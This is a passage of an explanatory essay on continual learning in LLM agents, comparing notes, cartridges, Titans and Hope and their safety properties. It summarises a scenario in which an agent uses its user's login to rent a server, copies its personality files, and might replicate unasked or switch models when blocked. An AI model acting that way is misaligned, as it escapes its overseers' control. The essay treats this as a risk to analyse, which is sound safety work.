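Developers could try to make the trained character stronger. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that reflection would never dramatically override good values if training instilled them deeply enough. A later essay in the series, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, calls for character training whose effects would last even if someone fine-tuned the weights directly. Frozen weights should help, since every session starts from the same trained character, whatever the notebook contains.

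Herd accepts part of this. In the discussion of the April 2025 essay, Herd writes that a learning agent is still built around a language model, so aligning that model remains important. In the September essay, Herd also expects a model with good values to lean towards good goals when it reflects, but considers this only one influence among several. Brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward support human values, and Herd thinks language models have no equivalent. Developers could have a separate model review each new memory before the agent saves it. Herd expects this to delay dangerous changes but not to prevent them forever. In another comment, Herd reports being somewhat more optimistic than in April 2025 about aligning models that keep learning, but still not very optimistic.

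## The view that limits and readability matter more than weights

Herd is also one of the seven researchers who wrote the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. The group's June 2026 essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, sets out a third view, in which the danger of a learning system depends less on where the learning is stored than on how far the system can move from the version that testers examined, whether people can read what it has learned, and whether many instances share it. Changes to the weights can usually move a system further from the tested version than notes can, and they are usually harder to read, though there are exceptions in both directions.

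### Bounded, readable and shared

The group calls updates unbounded if they let a system drift arbitrarily far from the version that was tested. In the refund agent, both notes and weights can have a limit. Suppose its score is 0.2 at release and the shop's software prevents learning from moving it more than 0.5 in either direction. The score then stays between −0.3 and 0.7, and the chance of a refund stays between 0.43 and 0.67, whether the agent learns through notes or through its weight. Testers could check both ends of that range before release. Without the limit, ten notes worth 0.45 each would raise the score to 4.7 and the chance of a refund to 0.99 without changing the weight.

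Nobody can limit the behaviour of a real model this neatly. A developer can restrict the length of a notebook, the number of weights that may change or the size of each step, but these limits affect behaviour only indirectly. In Herd's example, a one-sentence note about AI agents being people reverses a decision.

Readable updates give people several ways to step in. If an agent rewrites its goals in a text file, someone can read the new goals. If a strange idea is spreading between instances, a search of their notes may find it. If an agent has moved too far from its tested behaviour, its owner can delete the memories responsible. The group adds that a filter for dangerous material could examine what the agent kept, as well as what users showed it. How well these checks work in practice is a separate question, and they depend on a person or software reading notes that could run to a million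 words.

Sharing memory lets one copy's mistake reach the others. Several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already work from one instruction file, which the group considers an early example of shared memory. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per session of saving a harmful conclusion, it has a 63% chance of saving at least one over 1,000 sessions. A thousand instances sharing a notebook reach the same risk after one session each, and all of them then read what was saved. A correction would reach them all just as quickly if someone noticed the problem. The group worries most about memories that are both shared and unreadable.

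All three properties are matters of degree, and a developer can influence them. For agents whose weights change, the group suggests a little extra character training each day before the developer deploys the new version. This could pull a model back towards its tested character, but it would work as a limit only if the training reliably outweighed what the model had learned that day.

### Personality files that can travel

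Text also has a disadvantage: anyone can copy it. The group takes its example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by eggsyntax about agents such as those built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. A handful of text files define such an agent's personality and behaviour, while a language model provides the reasoning.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a harmless case in which a user, Alice, tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud hosting company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login details to rent a server, downloads the OpenClaw software from its public site, and copies over its personality files, including one named SOUL.md. The worry is that an agent might do this without being asked, and that its copies might do the same.

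The agent can copy its personality files without touching the model's weights. Those files might total 20 kilobytes, while a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB, 800,000 times as much. The leading developers also guard their weights closely. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this copying. An agent that had learned everything through its weights would have to steal them to take its learning with it.

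The copies still need access to a language model, so a company that spotted them could block them from using its model. The copies might switch to another one, since plain text works with any model that can follow it. The group concludes that text can be more dangerous than weights in this one respect, but it is still more concerned about ideas spreading through shared memories that nobody can read.

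### Titans: a memory that trains while it reads

Three research designs are hard to classify as either frozen or continually training. One of them, *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), addresses the amount of computation that long texts require. Language models normally use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Titans limits attention to a short stretch of text and adds a small neural network as long-term memory. The model updates this network's weights by gradient steps while it reads.

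For each token the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works roughly like a label on a drawer and the value like the contents. The memory network, M, has to produce the right value when it receives the key, and its error is

error = ‖M(key) − value‖²

A large gradient means that the token was surprising, because the memory did not predict it. The memory then updates as follows:

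S_new = η × S_old − step size × gradient

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

S carries over some surprise from recent tokens, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising moment. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory fades. The model sets η, α and the step size for each token, using rules learned in training.

Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should return the value 1 for the key 1. The step size is 0.25, and η and α are 0. The gradient is −2, so the memory rises to 0.5. When the same pair appears again, the gradient is only −1, and the memory rises to 0.75. If α then becomes 0.1 for ten unrelated tokens that trigger no gradient updates, the memory fades to 0.75 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.26.

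Only the memory network's weights change during use. The rules for making keys and values stay fixed, as does a set of trained vectors that hold knowledge about the task. The changes don't normally outlast the text that caused them, so *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies such updates as a form of in-context learning, even though they alter weights. A developer could save the altered memory and load it again later, and the changes would then last as long as the saved file.

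A person who inspects the memory network finds only numbers. They could use a log of the gradients to see which passages surprised the model, but not what the memory kept from them. It is also unclear how far a very long text could change the model's behaviour. The experiments covered language, DNA and time series, not refusals, in models of at most 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that missing code and vague design details made the original results hard to reproduce.

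### Hope: blocks that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* also introduces Hope, which goes further. Behrouz and colleagues describe an ordinary language model as having parts that run at two extreme speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the blocks that store most of the knowledge from training never change again. Hope fills the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Each block keeps its weights fixed over a chunk of text and then takes one step based on the whole chunk:

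new block weights = old block weights − sum over the chunk of (step size × gradient)

Suppose three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. During a document of 10,240 tokens, the fast block updates 20 times, the middle block 5 times and the slow block not at all. Fast blocks pick up new material and soon overwrite it, while slow blocks keep older knowledge. A fast block can recover some of that knowledge after losing it, because the slower blocks help set its starting weights.

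A modified version of Titans sits in front of this chain and can change its own learning rules. In the original Titans, training fixes how the model forms keys and values, but in Hope these rules keep changing during use, along with the rules for how large a step to take and how quickly to forget. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that almost all of Hope's weights can therefore change within one session.

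How long the changes last depends on the variant. In one, each faster block resets to a learned starting point when its context ends. Without such resets, a slow block could retain what it learned indefinitely. This is closer to the goal of Behrouz and colleagues, who want to end the division between training and use. Logs could record when each block changed and by how much, but a person could not read what it had learned.

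Their method for converting an existing model includes a kind of limit. They took Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, started the new blocks from the trained weights, and trained the result on another 15 billion tokens. The smaller the step size during use, the closer the blocks stay to their starting weights, and at a step size of zero they are frozen again. But a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour, so limiting the step size doesn't guarantee that the model will act as it did in tests.

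One experiment shows why developers might accept the risk. Models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, they performed much worse than when they learned each language separately. Adding three levels of memory almost eliminated the drop. A memory that retains Manchu while the model learns Kalamang might also retain a bad habit while the model moves on to other work.

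### Cartridges: frozen weights and an unreadable memory

A model that reads a document stores keys and values for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A model with 70 billion weights needs 84 GB to hold the keys and values for a text of 128,000 tokens. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a much smaller block of keys and values, trained in advance for a particular collection of documents.

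The block, or cartridge, starts out as the keys and values for the opening tokens of the collection. The model then receives passages of 512 to 4,096 tokens and holds conversations with itself about them, asking questions and answering them. Training adjusts the cartridge Z until the model gives nearly the same answers with the cartridge as it does with the passage c in its context. For any conversation x, the goal is

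π_θ(· | Z, x) ≈ π_θ(· | c, x)

The weights θ are the same on both sides because the gradient steps change only Z. In tests on long documents, cartridges matched the quality of keeping the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. Training a cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights took about half an hour on eight high-end chips, so cartridges suit documents that many people will ask about.

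A cartridge lasts as long as someone keeps the file. Software can load it into any session of the same model, and leaving it out restores the original model exactly. Software can also load two cartridges together. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined cartridges made from different companies' annual reports, and the model answered questions that needed both, with no further training.

A cartridge can't be read like a note because it consists of numbers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that stored activations like these could still be easier to interpret than a model's other internal numbers, because they correspond to a known text. But reading the source documents is a weaker check than reading a note. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge only to predict its source documents word for word, it memorised them almost perfectly but handled other kinds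 of questions badly. Cartridges trained differently on the same documents did better, so the source text alone does not reveal how a model will behave with a cartridge loaded.

Cartridges also expose a gap in the argument that a notebook is just another input to a frozen model. Even a guarantee that covered every possible text might not cover every cartridge, since training can create keys and values that no text would produce.

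### The systems compared

The table adds an ordinary notes file and a removable adapter.

| System | What changes | What persists | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Text only | The file, until someone edits or deletes it | Every word |
| Cartridge | A trained block of keys and values | The block, for any session that loads it | The source documents, but not the block's meaning |
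| Removable adapter | Extra weights beside a frozen base model | The adapter, until someone unloads it | The training data, if someone kept it |
| Titans | The weights of the memory network | Normally nothing, once the context ends | The size of each update |
| Hope | Almost all weights, at different speeds | Depends on whether the blocks reset | When each block changed, and by how much |

A rule based only on frozen weights would accept the cartridge and reject Titans, even though the cartridge can influence a model for years without anyone being able to read it, and the changes in Titans normally disappear with the context. The third view handles these cases better because it treats both as unreadable but also considers that a cartridge is easy to remove and that the changes in Titans are short-lived. By the same criteria, Hope without resets is unreadable, hard to remove and long-lasting.

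Some evidence also suggests that where a system stores its learning affects how much the rest of its behaviour changes. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared cartridges with adapters trained on the same material, then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam unrelated to that material. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of up to 0.96 GB, it fell only to 54.3%. This fits the claim that weight changes are usually harder to contain, although an exam score is weak evidence of whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

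None of these designs requires sharing, but costs may encourage it. A server normally saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that separate weights for each user would prevent this, and expects early applications to compute updates in advance and share them among many users. Sharing updates could therefore be the cheapest way to sell learning in the weights, but it could also spread a mistake to the most users.

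### Who would get an agent without limits

The group thinks it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public agents whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable. The risks give companies a reason to hold back, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes may be good enough for most office work. Companies might instead keep such agents mostly in-house and give access only to highly trusted partners working on difficult research, such as cancer treatments. Everyone else would get frequent snapshots of the agent, each thoroughly tested before it replaced the last.

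This forecast assumes that competition from open-source developers won't change what companies sell, and that regulators will tolerate a large gap between what companies use and what they sell. The group doubts the first assumption will hold for long. It expects open-source developers to release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is common. If those agents can do much more than agents with limits, companies may decide to sell similar ones. The introduction to the series, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, also warns that agents that learn only through text might lose out to competitors.

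Much depends on how large the difference in ability is. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model could never invent whole new fields of knowledge, and then build further fields on them, using its context alone. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks that if they can, their weights will have to keep changing.

Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the pressure towards continual learning "immense", because users want models that adapt to them and businesses want models that improve from feedback. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested continual learning is an easier problem than it looks, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That year is nearly over, and the products on sale still learn mainly through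 notes.

Weights that keep changing could also leave the lab without a public release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a scenario in which companies pay for a private model that trains continually on their code, documents and internal messages. A senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year, so even an expensive service might pay for itself.

Keeping the agents in-house would protect them from members of the public who want to corrupt them, but they could still do harm. The group is unsure whether the main risks will come from internal or external use. It also expects companies to want continual learning most for AI research, so an agent without limits might help build the next agent.

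## Is learning from context the same as changing the weights?

The views above differ partly on the mathematical claim that a model reading its context behaves exactly as if its weights had changed. A few lines of algebra prove this for any single output. But the matching weight change is usually different for each query, so the proof doesn't show that reading a context is equivalent to making one fixed change to the weights.

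### Early evidence from small models

Researchers first found the connection in linear regression, the task of fitting a straight line to examples. Suppose a model's context contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the model must predict the output for 3. One method is to train a tiny model, y = w × x, starting from w = 0. The gradient of half the total squared error is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so one gradient descent step of size 0.2 gives w = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

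Attention can reach the same answer without ever computing w. It multiplies the query by each example's input, uses the results to weight the examples' answers, and adds everything up:

0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6

The step size of 0.2 is built into the model's frozen weights.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can do this for larger regression problems too. Their layer leaves out softmax, the step that normally turns attention's comparison scores into shares that add up to 1. When they trained such layers on many regression problems, the predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step. They called the trained networks mesa-optimisers, a term for networks that have learned to run an optimisation process of their own. They also expected the finding to explain only a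 limited part of in-context learning. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that the best possible one-layer model of this kind takes exactly one gradient step.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a model with fixed weights can also perform ridge regression, which calculates the best line directly while keeping its slope small. Their trained 16-layer model behaved more like exact least squares than like a single gradient step. Which method a model resembled depended on its depth and on how noisy the examples were.

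These models had been trained only on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that language models learn from ordinary text and have quite different weights. For LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would require some matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

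Shen and colleagues also set a strict standard for equivalence, under which the weights a learning algorithm produces from the examples must match the effect of the context for every query. Ordinary gradient descent fails this test because it averages over the examples and so ignores their order. When the researchers gave LLaMa-7B eight news classification examples in ten different orders, its in-context predictions changed with the order. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis for real language models.

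### Turning context into a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoided most of these restrictions by proving a weaker result. They looked for a weight change that matches the effect of the context for one query at a time, and didn't require the model to be running any particular learning algorithm.

A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, attention turns the current token x into a list of numbers that also reflects the context C. Call this list A(C, x), and call the list that attention produces without the context A(x). A small network then processes the list, and its first step is to multiply the list by a matrix of weights, W. To make up for removing the context, a change ΔW has to satisfy

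(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides gives

ΔW A(x) = W (A(C, x) − A(x))

The rest of the small network sees only the result of this multiplication, so if the two results match, its output matches too. Many matrices would work. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x)ᵀ is the list A(x) written as a row instead of a column, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) puts A(x)ᵀA(x) in the numerator, which equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator. This only requires that A(x) has at least one nonzero number.

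The change is small in the sense that few numbers are needed to describe it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but ΔW is a single column multiplied by a single row, so 8,192 numbers describe it completely. This makes ΔW a rank-one matrix, which resembles a very small adapter. Dherin and colleagues call ΔW a token patch.

This derivation leaves out the path in real blocks that carries the input forward past the processing steps. The full proof accounts for this path by adding a second patch, which changes a list of numbers that the block adds to its output. In a ten-layer model trained on regression problems, the patched version without context matched the original to within about one millionth.

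### Why the patch doesn't carry over

A block with only two numbers shows how the formula works and where it stops applying. Let W be diag(2, 3), the matrix that doubles the first number and triples the second. For a query x, attention produces (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it, so the correct output with context is (2, 3).

The context has added (0, 1), which W turns into (0, 3). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and dividing by 1 gives the patch:

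ΔW = [0 0; 3 0]

The patched matrix is [2 0; 3 3], where the semicolon separates the two rows. Applying it to (1, 0) gives (2, 3), the same result as with the context.

For a second query, x′, attention produces (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The correct output is again (2, 3), but the patched matrix gives (0, 3), the same as the original matrix, so the patch has no effect on this query. Dherin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever A(x′) is at right angles to A(x), because the patch leaves W unchanged in every such direction.

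The second query needs its own patch, [0 2; 0 0]. Adding both patches to W happens to give the right answer for both queries. But if attention produces (1, 1) for a third query, x″, with or without the context, the combined patches double the correct output. The single matrix with the smallest total squared error over the three queries, shown in the last column of the table, gets all three somewhat wrong.

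| Query | Attention without context | Attention with context | Correct output | First patch | Both patches | Best single matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1.33, 2) |
| x′ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (1.33, 2) |
| x″ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 6) | (4, 6) | (2.67, 4) |

No fixed matrix can reproduce the context's effect in this example. The context moves the first two queries but not the third. Because the third query is the sum of the first two, a matrix's effect on it must be the sum of its effects on them. A note in the refund agent's notebook could be similarly selective. For example, a note that a batch of kettles was faulty might raise the chance of a refund for kettles without affecting refunds for shoes.

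### Llama, Gemma and other current designs

The original proof didn't fit the blocks in widely used models. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended it to every position in the text, to blocks beyond the first, and to a common kind of normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps. They note that their analysis still covers only one step of text generation.

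*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) then covered the designs behind Llama, Gemma, Falcon and Mistral, including models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Gemma's blocks lack the added list of numbers that the earlier proof relied on. The researchers patch two weight matrices so that the small network computes what it would have computed with the context, then adjust a set of scaling factors to correct the final output. A similar patch exists for any block whose weights can compensate for changes in both its input and its output.

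They tested this on a 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 with a request for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The original model read the request as usual. For the patched model, they recalculated the weights for each new token and left out both the request and the earlier words of the answer. With 32-bit numbers, both models chose the same token every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the models agreed 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon-7B and on a larger Gemma model that received an image.

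The patched model still depended on the context, because the algorithm first runs the original model with the full context and records what each layer produces. Goldwaser and colleagues note that the patches hold for only one particular history, need recomputing at every step, and do not directly provide a single update that would absorb the context for every query. They add that the existence of a patch doesn't show that the model runs this learning algorithm.

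Approximate patches can last longer than exact ones. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) collects the exact patches for a set of example tokens, then finds the one fixed change, or "thought patch", that fits them best. Dherin and colleagues tested this on a one-layer regression model. With only a few example queries, the fixed patch did worse on new queries than on the ones used to build it, but the gap narrowed as they raised the number of examples to 100.

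For some tasks, a fixed change to the model may come close to the effect of learning from context. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that a set of worked examples shifts a model's internal numbers in nearly the same direction whatever the query. Researchers could add that shift to a model that hadn't seen the examples. A fixed change seems most plausible for a simple, uniform instruction, such as always answering in French. A long notebook full of exceptions would be harder to reduce to one shift.

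### What the algebra means for risk

The equivalence shows that a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, which refutes one simple argument for freezing. The refund agent was an example with a single invented weight, and the token patch extends the point to the designs that companies use.

The fact that a patch exists doesn't show that a model has learned anything, useful or harmful, so it doesn't show that notes are as dangerous as weight updates. The formula holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. An untrained model that receives the shop's refund policy will produce gibberish, and there is still a patch that reproduces the gibberish without the policy.

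Dherin and colleagues show that the change in the patch as each token of the context arrives has the form of a gradient descent step. They acknowledge that any series of added changes has this form if one chooses a suitable error to minimise. Their better evidence is an experiment in which they fine-tuned a one-layer regression model on the same examples it had seen in context. Fine-tuning and the patches reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions. The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning and the patches would also be this similar when a large model reads, say, an argument against one of its refusals.

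The proof shows that every context has a matching weight change, but a given weight change may have no matching context. In the two-number example, suppose attention can only produce numbers between −1 and 1. Then no context can raise the first output above 2, while a training step could change the weight from 2 to 20 and raise the output to 20. The algebra doesn't settle whether text alone could remove a refusal, so a developer who wants to know has to test for it.

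The equivalence also doesn't cover how long a change lasts. If the software removes the note, A(C, x) becomes equal to A(x) and the patch is zero. A note persists only because the software keeps loading it, and each token then gets a new patch. So the third and fifth guarantees, that a session's effects end with it and that people can read and delete what the system learned, still depend on how the system stores its notes.

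Knoche's suggestion that notes recombine a model's concepts while training can build new ones also still holds, because a concept affects how a model handles many different queries, while a patch that works for one query may do nothing for the next. Fixed thought patches are closer to training in this respect. A developer who used one to save computation would replace a readable note with an unreadable weight change, but could easily undo the change by keeping the original weights.

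### A frozen model that can run any program

The token patch concerns a single output, but an agent with memory produces a long series of outputs, each of which can affect the next. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves that such a system can in principle carry out any computation, even though its weights never change.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simplified model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on the tape. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

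The language model was Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and ordinary software stored its memory as named entries. In each cycle, the software took the next prompt from memory, inserted the symbol at the head's current position, and sent the prompt to the model. The model's reply specified the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the prompt to use next, and the software stored all three. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the correct reply is to write a 0, move right, and load the prompt for state B.

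One of the states does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model could face only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and found every reply correct. Because the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, this proved that the simulation would never go wrong.

Without the memory, the model is only equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, because it can read only a fixed number of tokens at once (4,096 in the paper's example). The memory removes the limit on states, but only if it can grow without end. The method also failed with several other models, and Schuurmans could not get reliable replies to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

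The surrounding software did part of the computation, which the follow-up paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), treats as a weakness. The paper therefore removes the separate memory. Gemini 1.5 Pro instead reads from the front of a long string of symbols and adds its output to the end, so the string serves as its memory. A single set of instructions made the model apply 2,027 rules correctly.

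A universal machine can run a training program. In principle, a frozen model could keep the weights of a second network in its notes, calculate the gradients step by step, and write the new weights back. The system would then be learning by gradient descent while the model's own weights stayed fixed. This would be very slow. At one step per reply and one second per reply, a million steps of the Turing machine would take more than eleven days. An ordinary laptop could do them almost instantly, so an agent that can run code would have no reason to do it this way.

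In practice, this limits what anyone can prove about such a system. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. It follows that no method can determine, for every system with a frozen model and unlimited memory, whether it will ever reach some forbidden state. A developer might still prove that a particular system never will, especially if it has a narrow job.

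Limiting the memory makes the number of possible states finite again, though that may not help much. A notebook limited to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 can have 100¹⁰⁰⁰ different contents, a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. Testers couldn't check them all, so a useful limit would have to restrict what the notes can make the agent do, as the cap on the refund agent's score did.

The universality result shows that freezing the weights does not limit what the whole system could ever compute. It is weak evidence about what agents will learn on their own, because Schuurmans wrote the program and adjusted the prompts until the model followed them. How much a model can learn from ordinary notes is a separate, practical question.

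### A continual learner is also a fixed program

Knoche's case for freezing relied on the idea that a frozen model is a fixed function, while a model that keeps training changes its own function. But a model that keeps training also follows a fixed program if the program's input includes everything that has happened so far.

Let h be the history of a system since its release, including every input, output and rating. The starting weights and the update rule are both fixed, so the history determines the current weights, θ(h). The output for a new input x is then

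F(h, x) = π_θ(h)(x)

The weights change as h grows, but F never does. If the training involves random choices, they can count as part of the history.

The refund agent with online updates shows how this works. Each customer in this history received a refund and then left a rating, and the agent's behaviour follows from a table that anyone could have written before release:

| Ratings so far | Weight | Chance of a refund |
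|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Good | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Good, good | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Good, bad | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The table could go on forever, but no entry in it would ever change.

Research on in-context learning often describes learning this way. Akyürek and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as a fixed procedure that turns data into a predictor. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) remarks that one could call ordinary least squares, a method more than 200 years old, an "in-context learner" because it takes in examples and a query and returns a prediction.

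The same reasoning changes the earlier count of the checks needed for a guarantee. The frozen model needed only 1,000 checks, against a trillion for a model that had made three updates, but 1,000 is enough only if the frozen model keeps no notes. If it copies its last three inputs into a notebook, there are a billion possible notebooks, and checking each one with every possible new input also takes a trillion checks. The number of checks depends on how much information about its past the system keeps, and both weights and notes can store a lot.

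A defender of freezing could reply that any computer program is a fixed function in this sense, so the description is too broad to be useful. That is a fair point, and it applies to both sides' use of the phrase. A calculator and an autopilot both run fixed programs but aren't equally risky, and calling both kinds of learning fixed functions doesn't make notes and weight updates equally risky either. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs a more specific reason, such as how many queries a single change affects or whether people can reverse it.

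One such reason is that a tester can write a notebook that no agent has produced yet, load it into a frozen model and see how it behaves. With a model that learns through its weights, the tester would usually have to invent a history and train the model on it before testing it.

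## How much can a frozen model learn from notes and documents?

A frozen model with unlimited memory could in principle run any program, but that tells us little about how much a refund agent would learn from a year of its own notes. If it would learn little, frozen models are safer than models that keep training, because their abilities stay close to what testers measured. The sixth guarantee, that knowledge left out of training stays out, also depends on how well a model can use material that first appears in its context.

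### Room for notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes are enough for most jobs. HunterJay proposes that the model write two kinds of record after each task. Short memories, such as a company's preference for German, stay in the context permanently. Longer documentation goes into files, which take up no space in the context until the model needs to open them.

The essay estimates that half of a 1-million-token context would last 50 days, assuming the model adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day. HunterJay made up the daily figure and considers it close to the worst case, since few employees memorise roughly 6,000 words every day. Most memories could just point to a file. At 1,000 tokens a day, the same space would last 500 days.

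Writing good notes is harder than finding room for them. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh instance wouldn't, and predict how that instance will react to a note. HunterJay finds that one model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up notes where they don't belong. The essay suggests training models to write and use notes. One instance would do a task and write notes, new instances would use them on further tasks, and the reward would depend on all the results, minus a penalty for long notes. About 10% of the further tasks would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. HunterJay hasn't tested the idea, and warns that it might produce dense notes that people struggle to read. That would weaken the fifth guarantee, which relies on people being able to read what the system has learned.

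HunterJay expects notes to supply information but not intelligence, which would improve only with each new release.

### A datacentre sealed for a century

Steven Byrnes thinks there is a much lower limit on what a model can learn from notes. He imagines sealing off a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years. If the geniuses learned as people do, he would expect to find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy at the end. He expects nothing like that from language models with fixed weights, however long their contexts or good their notes.

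He explains why with a smaller thought experiment, in which developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts build on each other, so a chapter on eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication. A student spends weeks learning matrix multiplication, which changes her brain before she reads that chapter, but a frozen model has to work through the whole chain of concepts again for every token it produces. Its number of layers limits how many steps it can take each time. Byrnes thinks that the model's own notes don't solve this, because it has to make sense of them in the same way as the textbooks. Similarly, a student who received her own finished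 notes before the course would still need weeks to understand them.

Byrnes accepts that context can replace a small amount of training, and cites work by von Oswald and colleagues as an example, but his claim is about millions of updates that build on one another.

One critic replied that a model can build up its understanding over many passes by writing as it goes. Once it has worked out what a matrix does, it can write down the conclusion, and its early layers can read that later instead of deriving it again. If a model has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens, the longest possible chain of steps grows from 100 to 100 × 10,000, or 1 million. But the link between passes is limited, because the last layer's results can reach the first layer only as a written token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits.

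The critic agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought reinforcement learning could teach later ones to write explanations suited to themselves, try several versions, and notice when one isn't working. The two sides therefore disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass. Even if Byrnes is right, his limit applies to inventing new sciences, and a refund agent can learn a great deal without inventing one.

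Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried something similar in *Introducing talkie*. They trained models only on text from before 1931, then gave them examples of Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that shifts each letter five places forward and wrote one that shifts it back, by changing a plus to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily with model size.

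This fits Byrnes's prediction so far, but it is a weak test. The largest model had only 13 billion weights, errors in the scanned text held back its training, and a model can learn much less from a few example programs than from a textbook.

### Learning an unfamiliar rulebook

Many jobs require learning more than a preference, but don't require founding a science. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on material that experts had invented, altered or taken from obscure sources. In one case, a model had to learn the legal system of an imaginary country and then decide disputes under it. The models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, the success rate was below 1%, so almost all of this success came from the documents. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks such as finding a law in experimental data.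 Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these scores probably understate what a frozen model can learn now.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined back to the task or its documents, so missing information doesn't explain the failures. The paper also tested twelve methods of processing the context, and they did little better than giving the model the full text.

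Notes can do worse than raw history. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, models work through sequences of related tasks and can use what they learned from earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 with its history in context and 0.132 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 earned 0.189 and 0.104. With Mem0, a dedicated memory system, GPT-5.4 earned 0.148, though its gain from experience (0.224) was larger than with plain history (0.189). All these systems improved with experience while their weights stayed fixed, but the notepads evidently lost something useful.

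### Eight ways to learn, compared

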